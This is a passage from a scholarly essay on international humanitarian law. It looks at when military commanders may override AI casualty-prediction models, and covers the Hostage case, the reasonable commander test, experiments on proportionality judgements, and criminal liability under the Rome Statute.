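If the launcher is about to fire, the commander will not get a second chance to strike it, so choosing A over B adds 30 percentage points to the chance that the rockets are launched. If the rockets would kill 20 people where they land, A adds 6 expected deaths there and saves 5 near the launcher. The break-even point is about 17 deaths from the rockets. Article 57 does not prescribe this calculation, but *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* (Chapa, 2022) quotes the legal scholar Adil Haque's view that attackers must also predict the harm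 their attacks will prevent. Haque was writing about proportionality, but the British manual's reference to the importance and urgency of the target suggests that this harm also matters when choosing precautions. When the launcher is dangerous and there is no time for a second strike, the commander has a good case for B.

*The ranges overlap.* The model predicts 1 to 7 deaths for A and 5 to 13 for B. Plans with overlapping ranges can usually still be told apart. Suppose A is equally likely to kill 1, 4 or 7 people, B is equally likely to kill 5, 9 or 13, and the two results are independent. A is then worse in only one of the nine equally likely combinations, 7 deaths for A and 5 for B. With everything else equal, the commander should still choose A.

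In practice, the errors in the two predictions are often not independent. A mistake in a shared population table shifts both predictions the same way and may leave A the safer plan. Overlap between the ranges matters more when the predictions are close. If the model had predicted 4 deaths for A and 5 for B, with ranges this wide, the commander could reasonably decide on other grounds.

*The commander knows that the population data are old.* The commander must first try to get better data. Quéguiner writes that attackers must gather information about a target and its surroundings, using the most effective means reasonably available. If a drone overhead can count the people in the street within ten minutes, and the launcher is not about to fire, the commander should wait for the count. If no drone is available and the rockets are almost ready, the commander has to decide using the existing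 data.

A commander who chooses B because the data are old needs some reason to think that the missing information would change the ranking, such as a report that displaced families have moved into the building closest to A's aimpoint.

Following the model can also be unlawful here. Sari and Evans discuss a fictional case from a British defence laboratory in which a commander launches an urgent strike on the recommendation of an AI system. The system relied on flawed data or analysis about civilian movements, and the strike does excessive harm to civilians. If the commander had good reason to rely on the system and also considered the other information available, the strike was lawful despite the result. If the commander had no clear idea why the system recommended the strike and ignored other information, there was a breach. The same could apply to a commander who knows that the data are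 old, chooses A without checking further and kills many displaced people sheltering in a building.

### Whether a force must consult a tool it owns

So far the commander has had a prediction to follow or reject. A commander might avoid the problem by never asking for one.

No treaty rule mentions casualty models. Sari and Evans argue that a decision-support system that only informs the commander is neither a means nor a method of attack because, like the slides in a briefing, it neither delivers the explosion nor determines how it happens. The duty to take precautions in choosing means and methods therefore applies to the choice between two bombs, but not directly to the choice of whether to use the software.

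The duty to use the software has to come from the rules on information. Commanders must base their decisions on reasonably available information, and Sari and Evans take this to include what a commander could reasonably have obtained as well as what the commander already had. A prediction is reasonably available if the staff can produce it in five minutes with a tested tool already on their computers. In a planned attack, a commander would find it hard to justify not asking for it. Sassòli and Quintin reason similarly that drones give attackers better information and so raise the standard of information expected of them.

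US practice modestly supports this. In 2016 Defence Online reported that an update to the US Law of War Manual added examples of the precautions the military takes, including assessments of potential civilian casualties. Listing these examples does not mean the US accepts that the law requires an assessment before every attack, and the standard US procedure exempts some weapons from a formal estimate.

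The duty would also have limits. Sari and Evans contrast a headquarters that chooses when and where to strike with a patrol that walks into an ambush. Only the headquarters can reasonably stop to verify its targets with high certainty. A tool may also be offline, or its output may add little to what the commander already knows because nobody has tested it in the kind of city where the attack will take place.

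The tool might also be in a warehouse, or on a network that the unit cannot reach. Margulies would not blame the unit, because an attack planner cannot repair the army's supply chain while preparing a strike. The planner may lawfully work with poorer video unless a reasonable commander would find it too unclear to tell fighters from civilians. Margulies instead places a duty on the state. Article 57 opens with a general obligation to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, and Margulies reads this as already requiring states to make systematic efforts to reduce civilian harm, including by improving access to technology such as AI.

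Margulies's reading is broad. Quéguiner agrees that the opening obligation has legal force of its own and covers more than attacks, but Quéguiner's examples are troop movements, manoeuvres and similar activities before combat. Supplying software to units is further removed from the fighting. Even if Margulies is right, the state only has to act in good faith and according to its resources, so an outsider could probably show a breach only if the neglect was serious.

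A commander with a duty to consult a prediction must obtain the figure and consider it fairly, but does not have to follow it and may still choose option B.

### The comparison with precision weapons

Lawyers have already had a similar argument about precision-guided bombs. Dunlap reported in 1999 that the accepted view recognised no general duty to use them. Some lawyers supported this view because they thought attackers only had to respect proportionality. Others argued that a state with guided bombs had to use them everywhere, while some organisations and writers limited the duty to cities.

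A middle position has since gained ground. Quéguiner concludes that states have no duty to buy the most precise weapons, even if they can afford them, but must use the ones they have when that is practically possible. In 2009 experts convened by Harvard University published a non-binding manual on air and missile warfare. It contains no general duty to use guided weapons, but states that in some situations an attacker cannot meet the duty to avoid or minimise civilian harm without them. Sassòli, who helped draft the manual, thinks that experts from countries with major air forces had a problematic influence on it, and Sassòli and Quintin describe its rules on protecting civilians from air attack as the least that the experts could agree on. A state with a powerful air force would therefore find it hard to dismiss those rules as humanitarian aspirations.

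By the same reasoning, a state need not buy a casualty model, but once it has a reliable one, its commanders should use it where practicable.

Critics of a duty to use precision weapons objected that it would hold rich states to a higher standard than poor ones, although the law is supposed to treat both sides equally. Quéguiner replies that the rules exist to protect civilians, and that the word "feasible" already makes the standard depend on what each side has. The same reply applies to casualty-prediction models, because both sides have the same duty to do what they can, even if one can do more.

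Another objection was that states would stop developing precise weapons if owning them brought extra duties. Quéguiner answers that precision is above all a military advantage, so armed forces would want it anyway. That answer is weaker for casualty models, because a guided bomb helps to destroy the target, whereas a casualty model mostly helps the commander foresee harm to civilians. A force that feared being held to the model's figures might delay buying it, or buy it and switch it off. Margulies's duty on states would help to prevent this if states accepted it.

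Cost and scarcity also affect guided bombs and predictive models differently. Sassòli and Quintin reject price as an excuse for not using an available weapon, but they accept that a force may save a limited stock of guided bombs for the targets where they matter most. Producing another prediction takes little more than an analyst's time, so a commander can seldom cite scarcity as a reason to go without one.

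The comparison fails on reliability, because a guided bomb is more accurate whether or not the commander understands how it works, while a model helps only if its predictions are good enough to improve the decision. The case for requiring commanders to use a model therefore depends much more on testing.

### The moral arguments

Chapa and Filler both think that military leaders have moral reasons to use better predictions, but they start from different places.

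Chapa, who works for the US Department of the Air Force, imagines a commander choosing between an attack predicted to kill ten civilians and another predicted to kill a hundred. The commander picks the first, but for reasons nobody could have known, the predictions were reversed, and a hundred people die. Using the philosopher Derek Parfit's terms, Chapa calls the choice permissible in the *evidence-relative* sense, because it was right given what the commander could know, but wrong in the *fact-relative* sense, because of its result. Chapa uses the evidence-relative sense to decide whether the commander is blameworthy.

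But an armed force can improve the evidence before the battle, and with better predictions, the decisions that look right will more often be right. Chapa therefore argues that military institutions have a moral obligation to improve their commanders' predictions where they can. With AI systems, this means making the software easier to understand and teaching commanders how it works, so that they know when to rely on it. Chapa compares this with bombing, where a commander needs to know how often bombs hit and where they land when they miss.

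This supports giving a tested prediction a lot of weight when choosing between options A and B, without treating it as an order. It also shifts some moral responsibility for a bad choice to the institution that supplied the prediction and trained the commander.

Chapa's argument assumes that commanders intend to respect proportionality. A commander who treats the permitted number of deaths as an allowance to use up could use better predictions to attack more often, which could kill more civilians in total even if every prediction were correct. Chapa also expects that teaching commanders how neural networks work will help them anticipate failures, but offers no evidence for this. Sari and Evans point out that even the engineers who design such systems may be unable to explain how the systems reach their outputs. A commander would probably learn more from a record of how the tool had performed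 in similar cities.

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, is more concerned with the commander's conscience. Philosophers say leaders have "dirty hands" when they do something harmful to prevent a greater harm and remain morally burdened by it. Filler argues that commanders can dirty their hands by refusing to use AI when it could reasonably have reduced civilian harm, as well as by letting machines decide, which is the more common worry. A commander who keeps to a familiar but less precise human process accepts avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety".

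This is a good answer to a commander who chooses B out of a dislike of computers, because the people A would have spared don't benefit from a human making the decision unaided.

Filler gives just as much attention to the opposite mistake, firing on an AI recommendation without questioning it, and considers this no better than firing on an unverified report. A simple system that behaves predictably may be preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. A commander cannot settle proportionality with a number, because an algorithm can estimate the physical damage to a religious site but not what its loss would mean to the people who worship there.

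Filler criticises the commander who passes over a "less proven" AI option for a more reliable human process, yet also prefers predictable systems to inscrutable ones, and these claims are in tension. Filler requires the AI option to be more precise and to operate under rigorous constraints. But without test results showing that it was more precise in the conditions of this attack, the commander cannot know that the harm was avoidable. The charge of dirty hands is therefore fair when a commander ignores a tool with a good record, but much less fair when the commander declines to try a new one in a crowded street.

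## How does the law judge a decision made with little time and information?

Lawyers judge a commander's reasons for rejecting a prediction by how things looked before the attack, even if those reasons look foolish afterward. The rule dates back to the trial of a German general whose troops burned down much of northern Norway.

### The Hostage case

In June 1944 Lothar Rendulic took command of the German 20th Mountain Army in Lapland. That September, Germany's ally Finland made peace with the Soviet Union and gave the German troops fourteen days to leave. Two of Rendulic's three corps had to fight their way out over some 1,000 kilometres of poor roads. In October Germany recalled his four best divisions, cutting his army's strength by about half, and Soviet troops followed the retreating Germans into Norway.

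On 28 October Hitler ordered the devastation of Finnmark and Troms, Norway's northernmost counties. The next day Rendulic told his units to destroy every house and remove the inhabitants by force. The troops burned villages and isolated homes, blew up bridges and wrecked the ports, supposedly to slow a Soviet advance. Soviet troops instead stopped near the Tana River and last fought the Germans in early November.

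A US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Rendulic and other generals in what lawyers call the Hostage case. The charge about Norway relied on the Hague Regulations of 1907, which prohibit destroying enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently require it. The judges accepted that, in retrospect, there may well have been no military need for the destruction, but they felt "obliged to judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time" (United Nations War Crimes Commission, *The Hostages Trial*, 1949).

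So the judges decided only whether Rendulic had stayed "within the limits of honest judgment", not whether the destruction had been necessary. He knew that the Soviets had excellent troops, several land routes and enough ships to land behind him. He knew little about their intentions, because extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The judges held that on those facts he could honestly conclude that the destruction was urgently necessary, and that he had committed no crime even if his conclusion was wrong. In February 1948 they acquitted him on this charge, convicted him on others and sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

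The judges excused mistakes about the facts but not about the law. They rejected the generals' argument that military necessity could override the rules of war, and wrote that commanders must obey those rules even if it means losing a battle or the war. A commander can therefore argue in defense that the civilians seemed to be absent, but not that the battle was too important to consider them.

### A doubtful acquittal and a settled rule

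The acquittal shocked Norwegians. The main Nuremberg tribunal had found Rendulic's superior, Alfred Jodl, guilty on the same facts 500 days earlier, according to *The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage*, a chapter in a recent book about the case.

Nobuo Hayashi, one of the book's editors, summarises its findings in the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023). Historians who wrote for the book doubt that Rendulic held the belief that the judges excused. Records from the time show that he thought some destruction necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region. The wider plan came from Josef Terboven, the Nazi governor of occupied Norway, who wanted, for political reasons, to leave nothing and nobody for the returning Norwegian government. Rendulic and his senior officers saw the plan as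 a distraction from the retreat until Hitler ordered it.

In a trial transcript from the Nuremberg Trials Project, an online archive at Harvard, a witness from Rendulic's side was "quite sure political reasons were also considered" and said that the army had first chosen a "minor" solution. The witness still insisted that the officers had thought the order a military necessity. In another extract from the archive, a witness said that a combined Russian and Finnish attack would have destroyed the army. The fear of attack was probably real, but it is much less clear that this fear explains the burning of every house.

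The threat also changed over time. In a third transcript from the Nuremberg Trials Project, a general who reached the area around 26 November testified that the Germans were by then about three weeks ahead. Hayashi writes that by late November Rendulic had growing reason to think an invasion from the east was unlikely, although other threats remained. The prosecutors never asked why the destruction did not vary with the danger from place to place, and the judges did not work out what Rendulic knew, or could have known, at each place and date. A court must do this to apply the rule properly, because a belief that is reasonable in October may be unreasonable by December.

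The judges also gave little legal basis for barring the use of hindsight. They referred in general terms to the customs of civilised nations and warned against making the law too rigid. Sean Watts, another contributor, could not tell where in international law they had found the ban.

Watts nevertheless considers the rule settled, because states have since adopted it. Treaties now refer to the harm an attacker expects, and governments have written the rule into their declarations and military manuals. On joining Additional Protocol I, Britain and Canada declared that commanders must decide on their assessment of the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". Austria's declaration makes the information "actually available" decisive. When the United States joined a treaty protocol on incendiary weapons, it similarly ruled out judging decisions on facts that come to light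 after the action. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also uses the information available at the time as the standard for decisions.

Hayashi seems right that the rule would have emerged from another case if Rendulic had lost, since every decision in battle is made on incomplete information. The trial's faults do not undermine the rule, but they are a reason not to take a commander's account at face value.

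### Honest and reasonable

Honesty alone does not excuse a commander's error. The judges in the Hostage case wrote mostly about honesty, but they also required facts that could justify the decision "after giving consideration to all the factors and existing possibilities". Lawyers now treat this as a second condition, the reasonable commander test. According to Yasmin Naqvi, whose chapter Hayashi summarises, a commander who acts reasonably on the available information does not breach IHL by getting the facts wrong. Criminal law has a related defence, mistake of fact.

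Suppose the commander who wants to destroy the rocket launcher chooses the larger bomb, predicted to kill 9 people, over the smaller one, predicted to kill 4. The commander says the buildings around the larger bomb's aimpoint were empty because the residents had fled. If the commander invented this reason afterwards, the error was not honest. If the commander believed it because of a rumour that one radio call would have disproved, the error was honest but unreasonable. If a scout had checked the buildings half an hour earlier and the residents then came back unnoticed, the error was both honest and reasonable, and the commander has a good defence however many people died.

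Hayashi writes that attackers who make mistakes because they failed to check the available information act unreasonably and in bad faith. The claim of bad faith goes too far, because a careless commander can be sincere. That is why the test needs a separate requirement of reasonableness.

The best-known wording of that requirement comes from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which in December 2003 convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had besieged Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the judges imagined somebody reasonably well informed in the attacker's circumstances, who made "reasonable use" of the available information, and asked whether that person could have foreseen excessive harm to civilians.

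The attacker's circumstances include the lack of time and the quality of the equipment, such as the five-inch screen in the aircraft that hit the train at Grdelica. But the hypothetical person in the test is reasonably well informed, so a commander cannot rely on ignorance that a little effort would have corrected. The requirement to make "reasonable use" of information also applies to a casualty prediction. A commander who ignores a relevant figure fails the test, and one who accepts an obviously outdated figure may fail it too.

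The judges applied the formula to an unusually clear case, the shelling of a football match in a Sarajevo suburb. They held that although many soldiers were there, an attack on a crowd of about 200 people, including numerous children, would clearly be excessive.

The results of an attack still count as evidence. JINSA's *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality*, an article from an American security think tank, argues that critics must focus on the decision to attack, because they usually do not know what military advantage the commander anticipated, but it accepts that the effects are a relevant part of the assessment. If a strike predicted to kill 4 people kills 40, investigators have good reason to ask what went wrong. The cause may be a careless check of the target or an ammunition store that nobody knew about.

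### Who is the reasonable commander?

*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the standard as what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions. Valentin Jeutner, in the book on the Hostage case, compares the standard to the "reasonable person" of the common law and asks whose point of view it should reflect. The imaginary commander could think only as a soldier or could also consider how the attack looks to the people under it. Either way, a court needs some idea of what competent people would do, and experiments suggest that competent people disagree widely.

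Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, put the same two cases to 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. The cases were an attack on the enemy's main headquarters and an attack on a relatively small air base. The researchers told everyone that no method that did less harm would work. Participants who considered the target legitimate could then allow no civilian deaths, allow almost any number, or set a maximum.

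The table shows the median maximum for each group, followed by the range of the middle half of the answers.

| Group | Enemy headquarters | Small air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

Among officers who named a figure for the headquarters, a quarter would accept no more than 30 deaths and another quarter would accept 200 or more. Combat experience made no real difference. The Americans in both expert groups tended to accept more deaths than the others and disagreed more among themselves. For the headquarters, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles was more than five times the median among American officers, but slightly larger than the median among academics from other countries.

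The experts understood the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average each allowed more deaths for the more valuable target. But they could not agree on how to turn the principle into a number. Sulitzeanu-Kenan says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that nobody can name the multiplier that converts military value into permitted deaths. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), the English-language paper on the experiment, concludes that the principle may not protect civilians reliably even when both sides try to follow it.

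The written cases were short, and this probably increased the disagreement. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who replies to the experiment in the same volume, attributes part of it to different estimates of what the attack would achieve, which a real commander would know more about. The figures for the headquarters also come from only 361 answers, because many participants did not give a maximum. Still, a fuller briefing seems unlikely to close a gap between 30 and 200.

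Another experiment shows that the state of the war can sway the same kind of officer. Roblyer (2009), in *When Do Their Casualties Count?*, asked 187 American officers and defence civilians whether they supported an air strike. The scenario varied in whether the strike would probably kill 5 or 30 civilians, whether the target was two low-level fighters or two deputy commanders, and whether US forces were winning or losing. All participants read a legal opinion that the strike was lawful.

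Support for the strike was 72 percent with 5 expected deaths and 54 percent with 30. In the hardest case, with deputy commanders as the target and 30 expected deaths, 75 percent of participants who had read that their side was losing supported the strike, compared with 54 percent of those who had read that it was winning. The evidence for this last effect is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the effect was only borderline on a finer measure of support and about a fifth of the participants misremembered how the war was going. Participants also said whether they would attack, not whether an attack would be legal. Still, nearly half of the "winning" group opposed a strike that most of the "losing" group supported, and it would be odd to call either group unreasonable.

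The reasonable commander standard is therefore better understood as allowing a range of decisions than as requiring one right answer. A judge can ask whether any competent commander could have made the decision with the information available. This test protects a commander who accepts 60 civilian deaths to destroy a headquarters, but not one who accepts thousands to destroy a minor post. However, a survey of commanders cannot determine the limits of the range, because a whole profession can be too permissive and may also be too cautious about judging its own members.

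Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan accept that courts would rarely be justified in convicting anyone for a disproportionate attack. In the same volume, Amichai Cohen, an Israeli law professor, would instead judge the process, including whether the commander gathered the intelligence a reasonable commander would gather, planned to reduce the harm, gave a warning where possible and investigated afterwards. Cohen adds that in the few international convictions for disproportionate attacks, the attackers had not taken all precautions. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical sequel to the experiment, proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding.

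Cohen's approach is easier to apply, but a commander could complete every step and still accept far too many deaths, so proportionality has to remain as an outer limit.

This disagreement matters less than it seems for a commander who overrides a prediction. The experiment was about how many deaths a target is worth, and a commander choosing between two bombs for the same launcher does not have to decide that. Experts who disagree about everything in the table can still agree that the commander should use the less harmful bomb if it would work as well. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan think this duty to minimise harm gives civilians considerable protection, but they say researchers still need to test how reliably people apply it.

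Dorsey raises another problem, which is that a prediction may itself shape what seems reasonable. If software gives an early estimate, a commander may stay close to it even after new information points elsewhere, a tendency called anchoring. Statman and colleagues tested a version of this by mentioning 30 deaths to some participants before asking for a judgment. The figure influenced the academics and the public, but no such effect appeared among the officers. That is mildly reassuring, though a figure in a questionnaire carries much less authority than one from an official targeting system.

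### When the machine had the information and the commander did not

Rendulic lacked information because aircraft could hardly fly, whereas a commander today is more likely to have too much. Hayashi ends his summary by asking what "available" information will mean in future wars, a question that neither the Hostage judgment nor the Galić formula settles.

Suppose a drone is filming the buildings around the launcher while software scans the video for civilians. Eight minutes before the attack, five children enter the building next to the aimpoint. The commander attacks and the children die. The commander's legal position depends on what happened to the information about the children during those eight minutes.

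If the commander saw a warning about the children, that information was available to them. They may have had a good reason to dismiss it, such as a second camera that showed an empty doorway, but they must be able to explain it.

The system may instead have *displayed* the warning for two seconds, in a list with hundreds of others, without anyone noticing. Or the warning may have been *retrievable in time*, meaning that it never appeared on the screen, but anyone who searched for that building would have found it within seconds.

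Finally, investigators may have *found the information only on later analysis*. The children were a few grey pixels in the video, and a laboratory needed two days to identify them. Nobody could have known this before the attack, so the Rendulic rule protects the commander. The answer would change if the unit had already had software that could identify the children within a minute, because the information would then have been retrievable.

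The dispute is about warnings that the system displayed but nobody noticed, or that it stored where somebody could have found them. One view is that only what the commander actually saw should count. This fits the Hostage judges' concern with the situation as it appeared to the defendant, and arguably Austria's phrase "actually available". It is also fair to people who can read only one line at a time. Article 57 offers some support, since an attacker must cancel an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the harm would be excessive, and a warning that nobody noticed has not made that apparent.

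But under this view, commanders benefit from not looking at information. The Hostage judges rejected it in another part of the judgment. Wilhelm List, who commanded German forces in the Balkans, had received reports of the unlawful killing of thousands of people. As the United Nations War Crimes Commission records, the judges held that not knowing the contents of such reports "is not a defence", because staff send them to headquarters for the commander's benefit. If the reports were plainly inadequate, the commander had to ask for more. The judges also held that another general, Walter Kuntze, could not close his eyes and then escape punishment because he did not know what he was obliged to know.

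List's case differs from one involving a two-second warning because he was responsible for an occupied territory and had months to read reports about crimes by his subordinates. The judges also said that a commander could not "ordinarily" deny knowledge of reports, which leaves room for exceptions. Their reasoning still applies in one respect, which is that a force that installs software to warn its commanders about civilians cannot treat the warnings as if they were meant for somebody else.

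If taken literally, the view that everything in the system was available to the commander would abolish the Rendulic rule for any force with good sensors. The argument for it is that the armed force collected the information and civilians should not die because of a badly designed screen. But an investigator who knows where the children died can search for that building and find the warning at once, while the commander had to pick it out before anyone knew that it mattered.

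A better standard than either of the two is to judge commanders on what a reasonable commander and staff would have found in the time they had. This fits the British and Canadian phrase "reasonably available" and the view of Sari and Evans that commanders are responsible for information they could reasonably have obtained. It also makes the result depend on details that an investigator can check.

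Suppose the system produces 300 warnings an hour and each takes 20 seconds to assess. One operator would need 100 minutes to assess an hour's warnings, so missing one does not by itself show carelessness. But only four may concern the building next to the launcher, and someone who searches for that building can assess all four in 80 seconds. A reasonable staff would do so with eight minutes left, but could not if the launcher were about to fire in 30 seconds.

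False alarms do not change this much. If only one warning in twenty is correct, and the warnings are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of the four is correct is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

If the commander has 80 seconds to spare, a chance of nearly one in five that civilians are next to the aimpoint justifies taking that time to check. This would be different if the system had no search function and the operator had to scroll through the full list.

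Often other people, not the commander, could have prevented the problem. A second operator could have handled the 300 warnings, and a designer could have kept warnings about the current target on the screen until somebody dismissed them. Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale, also writing in the book on the Hostage case, point out that armed forces share knowledge with some of their members and withhold it from others. They suggest that whether a drone operator's belief is reasonable may depend on how people higher up formed their judgments about targets. Dorsey similarly warns that software can generate target lists so long that staff skip checking them.

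A commander who had no realistic chance of finding the warning may therefore be blameless while the state is still in breach, because the people who planned the attack or set up the headquarters failed to take a feasible precaution. The argument that a force cannot choose a fast method of attack and then plead lack of time also applies here, because a force that chooses to send one person 300 warnings an hour has itself made most of them unavailable.

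The same questions arise about the casualty prediction. A commander reads at 9:00 that the smaller bomb would kill 4 people. At 9:10, after a bus unloads nearby, the system raises that figure to 14. The prediction for the larger bomb, aimed from the other side, is still 9 deaths. If the commander uses the smaller bomb at 9:20, he or she is following a prediction that the system has already replaced. If unit procedure includes a final check of the figures before release, the new prediction was available, and the commander should have switched to the larger bomb or waited.

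## When would overriding a prediction be a crime?

A commander who uses option B, with 9 predicted deaths, when option A would kill 4 and work just as well, breaches the duty to take precautions. The International Criminal Court (ICC) cannot try anyone for that breach alone, because its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, does not make it a crime to fail to take feasible precautions. *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* (Corn, 2024) calls this omission unfortunate. A prosecutor would have to charge the commander with launching a disproportionate attack instead. That charge would fail because the launcher is important enough that 9 deaths are not excessive.

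An override is therefore usually a war crime only if the chosen option is so harmful that choosing it would be criminal even if the commander had no better one.

### Launching a disproportionate attack

Article 85 of Additional Protocol I lists this crime among the "grave breaches", which the Protocol classes as war crimes. The ICRC's *Grave breaches specified in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949* reprints the wording. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute contains a similar offence, and the International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, a guide for the court's judges, lists what a prosecutor must prove.

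| | Additional Protocol I, Article 85 | Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(iv) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Launching an indiscriminate attack that affects civilians or civilian objects | Launching an attack |
| Expected harm | Excessive | Clearly excessive |
| State of mind | Acting wilfully, knowing that the attack will cause excessive harm | Knowing that the attack would cause clearly excessive harm |
| Actual harm | Death or serious injury | None required |

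Under the Protocol, a disproportionate attack is one kind of indiscriminate attack, so the difference in the first row is smaller than it looks. The difference in the last row matters more. At the ICC, the crime is complete once the commander launches the attack, even if the bomb fails to explode. Corn adds that a commander who reasonably expected little harm is not guilty, even if many people die.

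The word "clearly" excludes close cases from prosecution at the ICC. The court also compares the harm with the "overall" military advantage, which, under a footnote in the Elements, may come later or in another place if the commander could foresee it at the time. A commander could therefore count the help that destroying the launcher would give to an offensive in the next valley.

The ICC offence applies only to international armed conflicts, including occupations. It would not cover a strike on insurgents fighting their own government, though some national laws do.

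Prosecutors have used the offence. Nasu reports in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* that the ICC issued warrants in March and June 2024 for senior Russian defence officials on charges that included causing excessive incidental harm to civilians. A warrant is only an accusation, and these cases do not concern casualty models.

A different war crime, directing an attack against civilians, does not depend on proportionality. If the commander chose B because it would kill more of the neighbours, the civilians were the real target, and 9 predicted deaths, or even one, would be enough for this crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) extended it to attackers for whom it was "impossible not to know" that they were targeting civilians, according to case extracts published by the Case Matrix Network.

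### Knowledge, mistakes and recklessness

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, people know of a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The commander need only launch the attack on purpose while knowing that it will do clearly excessive harm, and does not have to want civilians to die.

A *mistake of fact* is a defence if it means that the accused lacked this knowledge. Criminal law is more lenient than IHL on this point. A commander who believes a baseless rumour that a building is empty fails the reasonable commander test, so the attack may breach IHL. But a commander who truly believes the rumour does not know that the attack will kill the people inside, and so is not guilty of this crime. A court is less likely to accept that the commander held the belief if it is a foolish one.

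Mistakes about the law are usually no excuse, but whether harm is "excessive" is partly a legal question and partly a matter of judgment. For most war crimes, the accused need not have judged their own conduct. Under the general introduction to the International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes, for example, a torturer need not have personally considered the pain "severe". Disproportionate attacks are an exception, because a footnote in the Elements requires the accused to have judged that the harm would be clearly excessive.

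Taken literally, this would acquit a commander who expected 90 deaths and sincerely thought a broken truck justified them. It might even acquit one who never considered the question. The footnote also requires judges to evaluate the commander's judgment on the information available at the time, which suggests that they need not accept whatever the commander claims to have thought. This second reading is more sensible, because the literal one favours the commanders who care least about civilians. But it is harder to reconcile with a crime that requires actual knowledge, and a defence lawyer would argue for the literal reading.

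Lawyers also disagree about whether *recklessness*, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, is enough for the ICC offence. Corn writes that neither a reckless nor a grossly negligent decision to attack is enough. The wording of the Elements supports this. The drafters set a lower standard for misusing a flag of truce, which is a war crime if the person "knew or should have known" that the use was prohibited, but they did not do so for disproportionate attacks. Some scholars nevertheless argue that Article 30 allows for *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law concept close to recklessness, in which a person foresees a possible result and accepts it.

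Casualty models make this dispute more important because they deal in probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 30 percent chance that a building is full, in which case 90 people will die, and a 70 percent chance that it is empty. The expected number of deaths is

0.3 × 90 = 27

The proportionality rule in IHL covers harm that an attack "may be expected to cause", so a commander has to take those 27 deaths seriously. Article 85 refers to harm that the attack "will cause". A commander who believes the model and attacks anyway has accepted a grave risk, but does not know that anyone will die. A court could convict if recklessness were enough, but probably not if the prosecutor has to prove knowledge. A 95 percent chance that the building was full would make the prosecutor's case much stronger.

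### Subordinates' crimes and military offences

The doctrine of *command responsibility* has a lower standard. Commanders are liable for crimes committed by people under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine concerns other people's crimes, so its "should have known" standard doesn't apply to a commander's own decision to ignore a prediction.

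If a major approves an attack knowing that it will do clearly excessive harm, a colonel who learns of this the next morning and does nothing may be liable for failing to punish the major. If the colonel approved the attack personally, there is no subordinate's crime to punish, and the prosecutor must prove that the colonel knew the harm would be clearly excessive.

National and military courts can try lesser offences. Corn suggests that a reckless or grossly negligent attack might amount to dereliction of duty or reckless endangerment. Under the US military code, a grossly negligent decision to attack satisfies the mental element of manslaughter, but the prosecutor must also prove an unlawful killing.

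These offences fit a careless override much better than the war crime. If standing orders require a commander to review the casualty estimate before approving a strike, failing to open it could be dereliction even if nobody dies. A commander who picks B over an equally good A for no reason may find it harder to argue that the extra deaths were lawful acts of war.

### What a logged prediction proves

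Prosecutors seldom have a confession, so they usually have to infer from the circumstances what a commander knew. Corn explains that guilt must then be the only rational inference from the evidence. Suppose a targeting system recorded that at 14:02 it displayed a prediction of 90 civilian deaths, and that at 14:03 the commander dismissed the warning and approved the attack. This record is strong evidence that the system warned the commander, weaker evidence that the commander read the figure, and weaker still that the commander believed it.

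A civilian-casualty prediction is not evidence of the military advantage, so by itself it cannot show that the harm would be excessive. Corn gives the example of a field kitchen serving enemy troops, which is a lawful target. If the commander knows that the kitchen is in a school full of children and that the attack will probably kill or wound dozens of them, the imbalance is so obvious that a court can infer the commander knew the harm would be excessive. The same prediction for an attack on an army headquarters would leave room for doubt.

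Earlier log entries can help show what the commander believed. A commander who relied on the model in forty earlier strikes but claims to have doubted it in this one will need to explain why. A claim of doubt would be much easier to believe if the commander had often corrected the model's figures and later counts of the dead had supported the corrections. Corn would also look at the commander's wider record, including the precautions taken in other operations and whether the commander investigated suspected violations.

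Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, warn that if a system has changed since the attack, experts may struggle to reconstruct how it worked at the time. If the log records only the number 90, without the version of the model or the data it used, the court will be unable to tell whether the commander had good reason to doubt the prediction.

### Gotovina and the 200-metre margin

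Nobody appears to have been prosecuted for overriding a computer's casualty prediction. Scharf and Bazzy cite no prosecution over a model's output in their work on AI and war crimes. The nearest precedents concern other kinds of numerical evidence and other sources of information.

In August 1995 General Ante Gotovina commanded the southern part of Operation Storm, a Croatian offensive to take control of the Krajina region. Croatian artillery shelled Knin and three other towns, and prosecutors at the ICTY later charged that the aim was to drive out the Serb population. Gotovina had ordered the artillery to put the towns under fire. Corn, who testified for Gotovina's defence, recounts that the artillery commander understood this as an order to fire at military targets in Knin that the army had already selected, although the wording sounded like an order to attack civilians. An incriminating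 entry in a targeting log may likewise look quite different once a court hears how the people who used the log understood it.

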